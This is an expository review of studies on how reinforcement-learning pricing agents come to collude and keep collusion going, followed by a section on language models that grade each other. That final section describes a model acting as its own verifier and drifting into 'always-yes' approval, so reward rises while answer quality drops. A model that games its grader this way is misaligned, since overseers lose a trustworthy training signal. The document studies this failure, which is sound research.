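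Emmons and colleagues show that this difference holds generally. Except in degenerate games, where some agents are indifferent in a particular way, a local optimum of a shared policy withstands small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. Once the agents' policies can differ, small joint changes can therefore improve the result for the coin-tossing taxis, but not for the agents that always choose *b*. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best shared policy the researchers found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. In coordination games it was always deterministic.

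In some of the harder games, a single run found the best known shared policy only 24% of the time, while the best of ten runs from new random policies found it at least 87% of the time. Restarting helps a team because the designer can keep the run with the highest reward. With two sellers, keeping the highest-reward run would select the most successful collusion.

The theorem assumes that the agents share a reward and can shift probability to any single action. It holds approximately if their rewards differ slightly, but competing sellers' rewards differ a lot. If two copies of a pricing model both received the sellers' joint profit, charging the monopoly price would be the best joint policy, and neither copy could increase that reward by changing its policy alone. If each copy instead receives only its own profit, undercutting raises its reward for that round from 0.34 to 0.41 in the standard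 test market. The monopoly price can then be an equilibrium only if something else makes undercutting unprofitable.

### Equilibria that attract separate learners

If retaliation does make every deviation unprofitable, gradient training can preserve the collusion. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, worked out when agents with separate rewards converge to an equilibrium. Let π stand for all the agents' policies together, π* for the equilibrium, and $v(\pi)$ for the list of gradients, each taken from one agent's own reward. They call the equilibrium stable if

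$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$$

for every other π close enough to π*. The vector π − π* points away from the equilibrium, so a negative product means that the agents' combined updates push them back towards it. In the coordination example, the product near (*b*, *b*) is 6*pq* − *p* − *q*. If both probabilities are equal, it is negative below one third, which is also where the basin of attraction ends for equal starts.

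Giannou and colleagues prove that agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. The step size must start small and shrink over time, but slowly enough that the agents can still travel any distance. The gradient estimates may be noisy, within limits. The theorem also covers agents that observe only the shared situation, their own actions and their own rewards, if they keep exploring at a rate that falls on a suitable schedule.

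How fast the agents converge to an equilibrium depends on how strongly the updates push them towards it. For equilibria that meet a stricter, second-order version of the condition, the expected squared distance for agents learning from their own rewards can fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many episodes. If the equilibrium is strict, the push does not fade as the agents get closer, and with a small change to the update rule they reach it exactly after a finite number of episodes.

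The theorem applies equally to equilibria that are good and bad for outsiders. Applied to pricing, it would mean that training restores a collusive scheme after a small disturbance, provided the scheme is strict. Strictness is demanding because every change of policy has to lose reward, including changes in how the agent behaves in situations that never arise while both sellers collude. Giannou and colleagues assume that every situation comes up with positive probability, whatever the policies. Two sellers that hold their prices constant violate that assumption, so random updates could erode their untrained plans for retaliation without immediately reducing reward, until undercutting becomes profitable.

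The result is also only local. It does not establish how large the surrounding region is, or that learners starting from random policies will enter it. Several equilibria may each attract learners, some learners may cycle forever, and an unlucky run of noise can push agents out of the region. The proofs cover settings with finite sets of situations and actions, where agents update probabilities directly and project them back into the valid range. They do not cover softmax policies or neural networks.

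### When learners leave the competitive outcome

Local convergence explains how collusion can last, but not why agents would leave competition. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023), the answer depends on what information the agents use.

Possnig studies two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The market price is either high or low, and more total output makes the low price more likely. Collusion here means producing less than in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Each firm uses actor-critic Q-learning. A critic estimates the long-run value of each quantity in each situation, and an actor moves the firm's policy part of the way towards the quantity with the highest estimate, plus some random noise. If the steps shrink and the critic becomes accurate enough, long-run behaviour follows

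$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = B(\rho) - \rho$$

where ρ contains both firms' policies and $B(\rho)$ contains each firm's best reply to the other. Possnig proves that the firms can learn an equilibrium that attracts this process, with positive probability, and that they never converge to one that repels it. The argument extends to gradient-type rules, but the conditions below are for this best-reply process.

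Suppose each firm distinguishes two situations, A and B. The competitive outcome repels the learners exactly when

$$|BR' + D| > 1$$

$BR'$ is the change in a firm's best single-round quantity when its rival produces one more unit, and in this model it lies between −1 and 0. $D$ combines how strongly output changes the chance of moving between A and B with how much the rival's output affects the firm's profit.

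If the situation consists only of last round's price, $D$ is zero. The chance that the next price will be low depends on current output, not on the previous price, so the effects in the two situations cancel. The competitive outcome then attracts the firms, and they can learn it.

Possnig also considers firms that track a label. A high price leaves the label as it is, and a low price switches it from A to B or from B to A. Now the effects add up:

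$$D = \frac{2\delta\,h'(Q)}{1-\delta+2\delta\,h(Q)} \cdot \frac{u_2}{u_{11}}$$

Here δ is the discount factor, $h(Q)$ is the chance of a low price at total output *Q*, and $h'(Q)$ is how fast that chance rises with output. The fraction on the right compares how a firm's profit responds to its rival's output with the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output. Both quantities are negative, so $D$ is positive.

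This label can support collusion. The firms produce little in A and a lot in B. In A, a firm that produces more makes a low price more likely, and a low price switches both firms to B. In B, a firm that produces less makes a high price more likely, and a high price keeps both firms in B for another round. Each firm therefore has a reason to follow the scheme in both A and B.

The competitive outcome becomes unstable only if $D$ exceeds $1 - BR'$, which is between 1 and 2. In a simple market, where expected price falls in a straight line with output and costs per unit are constant, $BR'$ is −0.5. The threshold is then 1.5, but the formula never gives a $D$ above 0.25, so the firms can still learn to compete. Possnig's proof uses an S-shaped curve for the chance of a low price, which can rise steeply around the competitive quantity. It shows that some such markets have both an unstable competitive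 outcome and a collusive equilibrium.

Even when the competitive outcome is unstable, firms might cycle rather than settle on collusion, because the collusive outcome has its own stability condition. In a numerical example where the competitive outcome was unstable and the collusive one was stable, simulated firms that started near the competitive quantities moved close to the collusive equilibrium. The theory therefore identifies markets where this type of learner can reach collusion and will avoid competition, but not how common those markets are. Based on the theory, a regulator could check whether pricing programs react only to recent prices or also track a shared signal that can coordinate rewards and punishments.

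### How random errors weaken retaliation

Even if retaliation makes collusion an equilibrium, agents that often act at random may be unable to maintain it. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how quickly the incentive to cooperate disappears. Two agents each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and after any defection, both agents defect forever.

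Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting now earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. Cooperating therefore earns 16 more, so neither agent gains by deviating.

Now suppose that, while cooperation lasts, each agent defects by mistake with probability *e* in every round. A single mistake by either one starts the permanent punishment. An agent that compares cooperating with defecting in the current round, and expects the errors to continue afterwards, finds that the advantage of cooperating is

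$$\frac{0.9(1-e)^2(2+e)}{1-0.9(1-e)^2} - (2-e)$$

The last term is what defection gains in the current round, and the fraction is the future reward it puts an end to.

| Error rate | Value of the cooperative phase | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage if agents also err while punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 3.75 | 2.88 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 12.9 | 0.11 | −0.80 |
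| 40% | 12.1 | −0.45 | −1.28 |

The drop is steep because errors end cooperation even when no agent intends to defect. At an error rate of 10%, at least one agent errs in 19% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about five rounds on average. An agent that defects then gives up far less future reward. The advantage of cooperating becomes negative at an error rate of about 32%.

The last column shows the results without the assumption that punishment always gives a reward of 1. If agents also make mistakes while punishing, they sometimes cooperate, which makes the punishment less severe. The advantage then disappears at about 22%. Errors would do less damage with more forgiving punishments, but those punishments would also deter less.

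For a two-action softmax policy, the gradient with respect to cooperation's logit is this advantage times *e*(1 − *e*), scaled by how often the cooperative phase occurs, so the advantage determines the gradient's direction. If retaliation is in place and both agents err less than 32% of the time, training makes errors rarer. As errors become rarer, the gradient shrinks, even though the advantage of cooperating is close to its maximum. If both agents err more than 32% of the time, training pushes them towards defection.

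Collusion is harder to reach for agents that start at random, because neither retaliates yet. If each agent chooses either action with equal probability regardless of what happened before, defecting gains an agent 1.5 in the current round and does not reduce its later rewards, so the gradient favours defection in every situation. To reach cooperation, both agents would have to learn to treat cooperators and defectors differently while their own rewards favoured defection. The example therefore predicts that policy gradient learners will rarely discover collusion that depends on retaliation, but will keep it if someone installs it and their policies are nearly deterministic.

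### Testing the prediction in the pricing market

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) provide evidence on each part of that prediction in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Their main experiment concerns whether agents keep the same partner. Before running it, they tried to train a small language model to collude by policy gradient alone. It never did, so they investigated why.

They used the standard market's demand model with 33 possible prices. To test a pair, they froze its policies, let prices settle, forced one agent to undercut its rival and watched both for 25 rounds. They called a pair collusive only if it passed three checks:

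- On at least half the starting histories, prices showed a cut followed by a recovery of at least 50%.
- The profit index was above 0.6.
- The two agents' profit indices differed by less than 0.3.

The first check can overstate punishment, because a seller that is only giving its best reply to a cheaper rival will also cut its price. In tests where the rival could detect the price cut, Arslan and colleagues attribute a third to a half of the apparent punishment to such replies, for agents that also had a Q-learning table.

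To test the learning rule separately from the language model, Arslan and colleagues replaced the model with a table and gave it the relevant situation explicitly. Across 18 settings and five random seeds, policy gradient reached a collusive result at none of 265 final test points. Q-learning did reach collusive points with the same table and test, so the market and the table both allowed collusion. The team concludes that policy gradient was the obstacle, at least for the amount of training they gave it.

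When the researchers installed a collusive equilibrium, the policy gradient agents kept it at all 80 test points under a sharp policy, which nearly always takes its preferred action. Under a soft policy, which acts more randomly, they kept it in none of five seeds. This is the pattern expected from the prisoner's dilemma, although the pricing market has different rewards and its threshold need not be near 32%.

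| Agent | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, table | No collusion installed | Collusive at 0 of 265 points |
| Policy gradient, sharp policy | Installed collusion | Kept at 80 of 80 points, five seeds |
| Policy gradient, soft policy | Installed collusion | Kept in 0 of 5 seeds |
| Language model alone | Installed collusion | Lost within 250 rounds, 0 of 8 points, two seeds |
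| Language model with Q-learning table | Installed collusion | Kept at 28 of 30 points, seven seeds |

The language model alone lost installed collusion within 250 rounds, and random errors may have contributed. In the version Arslan and colleagues used for their main experiment, the part of the model that sets prices could not give any price a probability above 90%. If the same limit applied here, each agent strayed from its preferred price in at least 10% of rounds.

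The language model's failure has another possible explanation. A separate test found that the model's price-setting layer could not use its internal representation to pick out the situation in which the rival had cut its price and the agent had not. An agent that cannot recognise this situation cannot retaliate selectively, however sharp its policy is. A control agent with a separate entry for each situation had a regret (a measure of lost reward) of about 1%, compared with 50% to 56% for the versions that used the shared representation. We therefore cannot tell from the language model's failure which of the two problems was decisive. The comparison between sharp and soft policies is more informative about errors.

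Training the language model alone also moved it towards competition. In three later 4,000-round runs in each condition, its profit index averaged 0.18 with a fixed partner and 0.11 with changing partners. Random pricing would have scored 0.38. None of the 48 test points was collusive.

These experiments are small. The 80 successful points come from only five seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent successes. The early language-model runs were part of development, not a planned comparison. Arslan and colleagues limit their claim to the settings and training budget they tried, so other gradient methods might do better.

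### A gradient method that sometimes colludes quickly

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests one such method, soft actor-critic, in the standard market with continuous prices. A neural network, the critic, estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation. A second network, the actor, shifts its prices toward those the critic rates more highly. When the critic learns from one price, its estimates for nearby prices change too, whereas a table-based Q-learner changes one entry at a time. The critic can also reuse stored experience from earlier rounds.

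This made learning much faster. Some pairs learned high prices backed by retaliation within about 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices changed once an hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years.

Frick froze the learned policies after 50,000 rounds, removed their randomness and forced each agent in turn to undercut its rival for one round. Over 100 runs with two agents each, 36% of these deviations were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival typically cut its price and both prices then climbed back. Of these unprofitable deviations, 83% were still unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five rounds.

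The 36% figure is not by itself evidence of collusion, because deviation can also be unprofitable when a seller already charges close to the competitive price and has little to gain from changing it. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level, the figure was 41%. Average profits were also modest, with a mean profit index of about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives for uniform random pricing. Individual runs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. The evidence for collusion comes from the runs that combined high prices with effective retaliation.

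Frick's result conflicts less with Arslan and colleagues' result than it first appears to. Even Frick's most profitable runs only just reached the profit level that Arslan and colleagues required, so few if any would have passed their test for collusion. The learning methods also differ. Arslan and colleagues' policy gradient learned only from actions its current policy had sampled, while soft actor-critic learned from stored experience and from the critic's estimates of prices it had not recently tried.

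Soft actor-critic may also be better at limiting the damage from errors. It has to keep a minimum amount of randomness on average, but the amount can vary between situations. Frick notes that an agent can explore less while colluding and more in situations it has rarely visited. This would help it keep colluding, because random behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma does the most damage during cooperation. Frick did not test this possible explanation separately. The deviation test also switched the randomness off, so it does not show whether retaliation would deter undercutting while both agents were still exploring.

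In most of the remaining cases, a profitable deviation existed but gained very little. Across all the tests at 50,000 rounds, the median gain averaged 0.0029% of profit per round over the 100 rounds after the deviation began, or about 0.3% of a single round's profit in total. An agent learning from such a small gain could stay near its current price for a long time without being in equilibrium.

Frick reports that PPO, a policy gradient method, behaved differently again, reaching a profit index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could profit by undercutting an agent that never retaliates, so the theorems about stable equilibria give no reason to expect these prices to last. Frick mentions the result only briefly and does not follow the PPO agents for long enough to show whether further training would bring the prices down.

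Frick's simulations also leave open how long learned retaliation lasts. Agents that had learned it by round 50,000 tended to keep it, but only until all the rounds in their stored experience were nearly identical. Possnig's proofs about actor-critic learners do not settle the question either because, as Frick points out, they do not extend to large neural networks with random policies, or to agents that maximise average profit without discounting.

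## How Q-learning agents stop testing better prices

Q-learning has no policy gradient, but agents that use it can get stuck for a related reason. Once exploration has faded, an agent that underestimates an action's value may never take that action again, and so never correct the estimate.

### How an estimate goes stale

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the long-run value of action *a* in situation *s*. When the agent takes *a*, receives reward *r* and reaches situation $s'$, it makes the update

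$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse a market with two sellers, who have no costs and each charge either 0.5 or 2. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy them all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A seller therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival charges.

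Suppose both sellers ignore future profit, always charge the price with the higher estimated profit, and use a learning rate of 0.1. Each starts with an estimate of 1.2 for the low price and 1 for the high price.

| Round | Both charge | Each earns | Estimate for 0.5 afterwards | Estimate for 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.143 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.091 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.044 | 1 |
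| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.965 | 1 |
| 6 onwards | 2 | 1 | 0.965 | 1 |

After round 5, the low price looks slightly worse than the high one, so both sellers switch and never go back. Their estimate of 0.965 for the low price comes from rounds in which the rival also charged 0.5. Against a rival that charges 2, the low price would earn 1.25, but neither seller finds this out. If the estimate for the high price had started below 0.625, both sellers would have kept charging 0.5.

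A Q-learner can leave such a trap faster than a policy gradient learner. If one seller tried the low price twice while its rival still charged 2, its estimate of that price's value would rise to 0.993 and then to 1.019. The low price would then rank first, and the seller would switch to it completely. A policy gradient learner with a softmax policy would become only slightly more likely to choose the low price after each test.

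### High prices without threats

Agents can keep colluding even if they occasionally explore, because a successful undercut soon changes what the rival does. Banchio and Mantegazza show this in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each start with 2 dollars and either put it into a shared pool (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The pool grows by a factor *g*, and the agents split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each ends up with 3.6 dollars if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 1.8 and the defector gets 3.8.

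Defecting always earns 0.2 more, and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot retaliate. They choose at random in 10% of rounds, which means that each takes its less favoured action in 5% of them. Even so, they cooperate most of the time, in a repeating cycle:

1. Both agents favour cooperation. Now and then one defects by chance, usually while the other cooperates, and earns 3.8. Its estimate for defection slowly rises until it exceeds its estimate for cooperation.
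2. That agent starts defecting regularly. Its partner now earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so the partner's estimate for cooperation drops and it defects too.
3. Both agents now earn 2 by defecting, and their estimates for defection fall fast because they update them in 95% of rounds. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, and still mostly reflect the time when both cooperated.
4. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both agents return to it at almost the same time. Neither cooperates alone for long enough to learn how little that earns.

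Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each one's rewards depend on both agents' actions, so their errors rise and fall together. The pattern disappears if the agents also update their estimates for actions they did not take.

They prove that agents with identical starting estimates can stay in this pattern indefinitely if the exploration rate is below

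$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For *g* = 1.8, the limit on the exploration rate is two thirds, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. The formula implies that agents that explore in 10% of rounds would favour cooperation about 99% of the time. If the starting estimates differ, the system behaves chaotically, but its averages in simulations are similar.

High prices do not prove that agents threaten each other, because spontaneous coupling can also raise prices. But coupling cannot fully explain the high prices in the standard test market, because most of the extra profit there disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed the agents' memory.

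### From constant defection to cooperation

Agents with memory can learn to retaliate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study agents that remember both actions from the previous round. They prove that a pair that starts by always defecting can end up with a policy called Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift), in which an agent cooperates if both agents chose the same action last round and defects otherwise.

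The proof covers self-play, in which both agents act from one shared table. With Banchio and Mantegazza's rewards at *g* = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6 and no exploration, defecting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. The estimate for defecting after joint defection therefore moves towards 5. If the untested estimate for cooperating in that situation is above 5, cooperation eventually ranks first and both agents try it.

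The agents still defect after joint cooperation, so they now alternate between cooperating and defecting. As they do, their estimate for defecting after joint cooperation moves towards 6.5. If their untested estimate for continuing to cooperate is higher than that, they switch again and cooperate in every round, which is worth 9. The theorem's main conditions are therefore that the first untested estimate starts between 5 and 6.5, and the second between 6.5 and 9. In both steps, an optimistic estimate persists until the estimate for the alternative falls below it.

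The end point is a real equilibrium. An agent that defects against a Pavlov partner earns 3.8, then 2 while both defect, then 3.6 in every later round. That is worth 8.24 in total, less than the 9 it gets by cooperating. But the agents never learn this retaliation from experience. They share a table and, without exploration, always act alike, so one never defects alone. Their response to a lone defection is left over from the starting table, which made them defect in every situation.

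Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore a little. If the learning and exploration rates are low enough, the two agents very probably reach Pavlov or the alternating policy. In simulations, no pair cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2. A small neural network trained against a copy of itself also reached Pavlov, after about 6,000 iterations. The proof assumes the agents share a Q-table, but the team cites earlier simulations in which agents with separate tables also played Pavlov most of the time.

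### Locking in a price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove related results for sellers with separate tables, for any number of sellers and prices. As in the standard test market, each seller remembers all the prices from the previous round. After exploration ends, the sellers charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold:

- Each seller's table ranks the high price first, both in the situation in which exploration ends and in the one where everyone has just charged the high price.
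- In the latter situation, no other price has an estimate above the value of earning the collusive profit forever.

In the standard market, the monopoly profit of about 0.34 per round is worth roughly 6.8 at a discount factor of 0.95. If a seller keeps charging the monopoly price, its estimate for that price approaches 6.8. If its table held a value of 7.5 for undercutting, the seller would eventually switch to undercutting, so the second condition rules out such a value. Neither condition depends on what undercutting would earn.

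Chica and colleagues also prove that sellers can reach this state when all their estimates start at zero. They follow one possible run in which every seller happens to draw the high price in every round of exploration. The estimate for the high price rises above zero, while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero because nobody has tried it. With two sellers and 15 prices, the resulting lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most 1 in 50,625, because both sellers must randomly draw the high price in each of the first two rounds. The true probability could be much higher, since many other runs may end the same way, but the proof doesn't show that lock-in is common.

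The same argument works for the competitive price as long as it earns some profit. So chance events during exploration can lead two pairs of agents with identical settings to settle on different prices.

After long exploration, the sellers may have tried undercutting many times, so a low estimate of its value could reflect real punishment. Chica and colleagues describe Q-tables that would produce a grim trigger policy, in which sellers charge the high price until someone deviates and then charge the competitive price forever. In the standard market, this policy would deter undercutting at any discount factor above about 0.4. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore sustain collusion this way, but we cannot determine from theory alone whether they learn to.

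### What the agents deter

To examine what trained agents learn, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the standard market for two million rounds each, then froze their policies and turned off exploration. The price index of 0.67 in their replication is the average for these pairs.

They first repeated the 2020 test of a forced one-round price cut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs. In 98% of pairs, both agents returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, on average within five rounds. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as retaliation.

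The agents' return to their earlier prices is, by itself, weak evidence of punishment. Once their policies are frozen, each round's prices determine the next round's. Only 225 price combinations are possible, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs of agents, or 89%, every starting combination led to the same price combination or cycle, so these agents would return to it after any disturbance, whoever caused it.

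Training made pairs return to their earlier prices more often and more quickly. Trained pairs returned exactly to those prices in 99% of trials and took about 5 rounds, compared with 70% of trials and about 14 rounds for pairs with random Q-tables.

The agents also reacted to a price increase much as they did to a cut. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised one agent's price to the monopoly level for one round, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs. No human cartel is known to have a rule of cutting prices when a member raises them, but the agents' reaction could still be punishment, because a collusive scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price.

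In another test, the agents met a scripted rival that cooperated until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. About 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. The agents were frozen and could not learn how this rival behaved, so the result mainly shows that their cooperation does not carry over to a new partner. Rematching frozen agents from different training runs also removed most of the collusion.

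The tests of profitability are more informative, because they use the partner each agent trained with.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Undercut for one round, then follow the learned policy | Unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%) |
| Average effect of that cut on discounted profit | Gain of 0.035, then losses of 0.208 |
| Best possible response to the frozen partner | Raises discounted profit by 17.5% on average, median 16.2% |
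| Agents already at a best response | 124 of 2,048; both agents in only one pair |
| Five pairs trained to the original stopping rule | One-round cut unprofitable in all five; best response gains 10.4% on average |

A brief price cut can lose money even if a longer plan would make money. Suppose an agent earns 10 per round while colluding. It undercuts its rival for one round and earns 12. It then returns to its usual policy, but the rival retaliates, and the agent earns 5, 5 and 8 in the next three rounds before prices recover. Over the four rounds it earns 30, when it would have earned 40 by continuing to collude.

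The rival reacts to both agents' latest prices. After the agent undercuts and earns 12 in the first round, a different price in the second round might earn 9 and bring the rival straight back to its high price. The agent could then undercut again and alternate between earning 12 and 9, for a total of 42 over four rounds. But to find this pattern, it would have to know how the rival reacts in situations that hardly ever arise while both collude.

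### How exploration builds the basin and then seals it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute both the wide basin and the untried plans to shrinking exploration. Early in training, the agents make many random choices, so they visit many situations and update their estimates for them. As exploration fades, they spend more and more time near one set of prices. Their policies become well adjusted to each other there, but their estimates elsewhere rest on a few old samples or on the starting values.

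Agents quickly lose the opportunity to correct those estimates. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses an exploration rate that falls exponentially, with a decay constant of 0.00001. Starting from 100%, the rate would be about 37% after 100,000 rounds, 0.7% after 500,000 and 0.005% after a million. After that, an agent would make only four or five more random choices, however long training continued.

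Agents first lose the ability to test plans with several steps. At an exploration rate of 1%, an agent randomly chooses any particular one of the 15 prices about once in 1,500 rounds, and a particular sequence of two prices about once in 2.25 million. It may therefore learn that a one-round price cut loses money long before it learns which price would have been best to charge next.

After exploration ends, two agents whose prices stay constant each update only one entry in their tables. If the price for that entry still ranks first, no other entry changes. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for situations that occur but may be wrong for others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion survives because the agents never try the profitable deviations, though they offer this as an interpretation, not a theorem.

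If their account is right, collusion should fall when the same amount of training has to cover more situations. To test this, they divided the same price range into more prices and kept training at two million rounds, again with 1,024 pairs for each setting. An agent updates one entry per round, so the average number of updates per entry is two million divided by the number of entries.

| Prices | Entries in each table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index |
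|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The index falls as predicted, but this result does not rule out retaliation, because agents would also find it harder to learn punishments with only two updates per table entry. At 200 prices, most entries never receive an update. Increasing training in proportion to the table's size could separate the effect of finer prices from that of less training per entry.

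### Why the dispute over retaliation continues

Calvano and colleagues' main argument for retaliation rests partly on prices returning after a cut. In their 2020 study, most of the extra profit also disappeared when the agents cared much less about the future. This makes sense if agents avoid undercutting because it lowers their later profit. Agents that had never tried a lower price would have less reason to respond to a change in patience.

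*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* adds visual evidence for retaliation. It maps which prices follow which when agents choose among four prices. In the maps shown, a departure from the usual prices almost always leads to a pair of very low prices and then back to the usual prices.

Advocates of the retaliation account do not claim that every high price depends on retaliation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion, in which algorithms charge high prices even where collusion could not be an equilibrium. They focus on how much and how agents explore. An earlier version, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), maintains that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Chica and colleagues classify their lock-in from a table of zeros as spurious by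 this standard.

Sivachandran and Paleja, whose remedy penalises retaliation, formalise the idea by describing the learned policies as a simple penal code, which consists of a collusive price path and a punishment path for each agent that leaves it. However, their definition of a collusive policy already requires such a code. Their observation that agents which collude in this sense carry out a penal code therefore follows from the definition, and cannot show that trained agents learned to punish.

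Both sides accept that a one-round price cut usually loses money. Calvano and colleagues count the rival's response as a working punishment because it makes that cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that the response may discourage simple undercutting, but they require a punishment scheme to make the best available deviation unprofitable too. Nearly all their pairs of agents fail that test. If they are right, the plateau persists because the simple deviation is unprofitable and the agents don't try the more elaborate one.

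Two studies' measurements also differ, and the reason is unresolved. The 2020 study found that about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the usual path of play, where suboptimal choices caused an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found both agents at a best response in just one pair out of 1,024. They attribute the difference to the earlier calculation, which, as they understand it, changed a single action and then returned to the agent's old policy. If it instead allowed the best possible continuation, the findings would conflict, and differences in training would be a more likely explanation.

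The training differed in that the 1,024 pairs had a fixed number of rounds and the simulation restarted them from random prices every 10,000 rounds. Only five pairs were trained to the original stopping rule. They still had profitable deviations, but the average gain was smaller. Training more pairs that way would show whether the remaining 10.4% is typical.

Agents may also differ in how well they deter a capable rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and computed the best response to each frozen policy. Some policies still earned collusive profits against a partner that played its best response, while others were easy to exploit. Yet Luo et al. found no evidence of credible threats, meaning punishments that an agent would gain by carrying out. A frozen agent can deter its partner without a credible threat because it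 follows its Q-table even when retaliating lowers its own profit. If it resumed learning and had to punish often enough, it might stop retaliating.

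## Language models that reward each other during training

In the pricing market, customer demand determines the profit from each pair of prices, and the sellers cannot change that rule. Developers who train language models often take the reward from another language model, which grades the answers. If the grader is learning too, training can raise the reward by changing the grader. The measured reward may then reach its maximum while the answers get worse. At that point every answer earns the same reward, so the model gets no signal to improve.

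### Why leniency can pay better than good work

Suppose a model writes a good answer half the time, and a grader approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.60. If the model learned to write only good answers, the average would rise to 0.90. If the grader approved everything instead, the average would be 1.00, even though half the answers would still be bad.

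Let $g$ be the share of good answers, and $v_G$ and $v_B$ the approval rates for good and bad ones. The average reward is $V = g\,v_G + (1-g)\,v_B$, and a small change in training alters it by

$$dV = (v_G - v_B)\,dg + g\,dv_G + (1-g)\,dv_B$$

The first term is the reward from writing better answers. The other two are the reward from grading more leniently, and they disappear if the grader is fixed.

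The next table shows what happens if the grader becomes more lenient while the answers stay the same. Each row adds an amount to the grader's approval logit, for good and bad answers alike. The last column is the slope of the average reward with respect to the logit for writing a good answer.

| Added to approval logit | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Average reward | Slope for better writing |
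|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 89.6% | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 0.0014 |

At the start, the slope for leniency is also 0.150, so gradient ascent relaxes the grading as fast as it improves the writing. But leniency shrinks the gap between $v_G$ and $v_B$, which is the only incentive to write better answers. By the last row, the slope for better writing has fallen by a factor of about 100.

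Two separate models that grade each other have less incentive to be lenient than a single network that plays both roles. A generous grade raises the partner's reward, not the grader's, so the grader benefits only if the partner grades generously in return or if approval itself earns a reward, as it usually did for Cahyono's pairs of checkers. A single network doesn't need this exchange because both roles depend on the same weights.

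### A model that learns to approve everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist. A request for a list of a certain length about Paris that avoids one word, for instance, would have separate items for the length, the subject and the banned word. A verifier then marked each item yes or no. In the simplest version, the reward was the share of items marked yes, so meeting two of the three requirements earned 2/3.

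In one experiment, Dash and colleagues used the model they were training as the verifier too, with no safeguards. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that an ordinary program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, although the measured reward improved. They call this always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost every item of almost every answer and the generator no longer gets a useful signal.

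They give two reasons why a shared model is prone to collusion. First, as the equation above shows, the reward rises whether the answers improve or the verifier becomes more permissive, and ordinary training does not favour either. Second, the generator and verifier have the same blind spots, so the answers the model most readily writes may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when grading.

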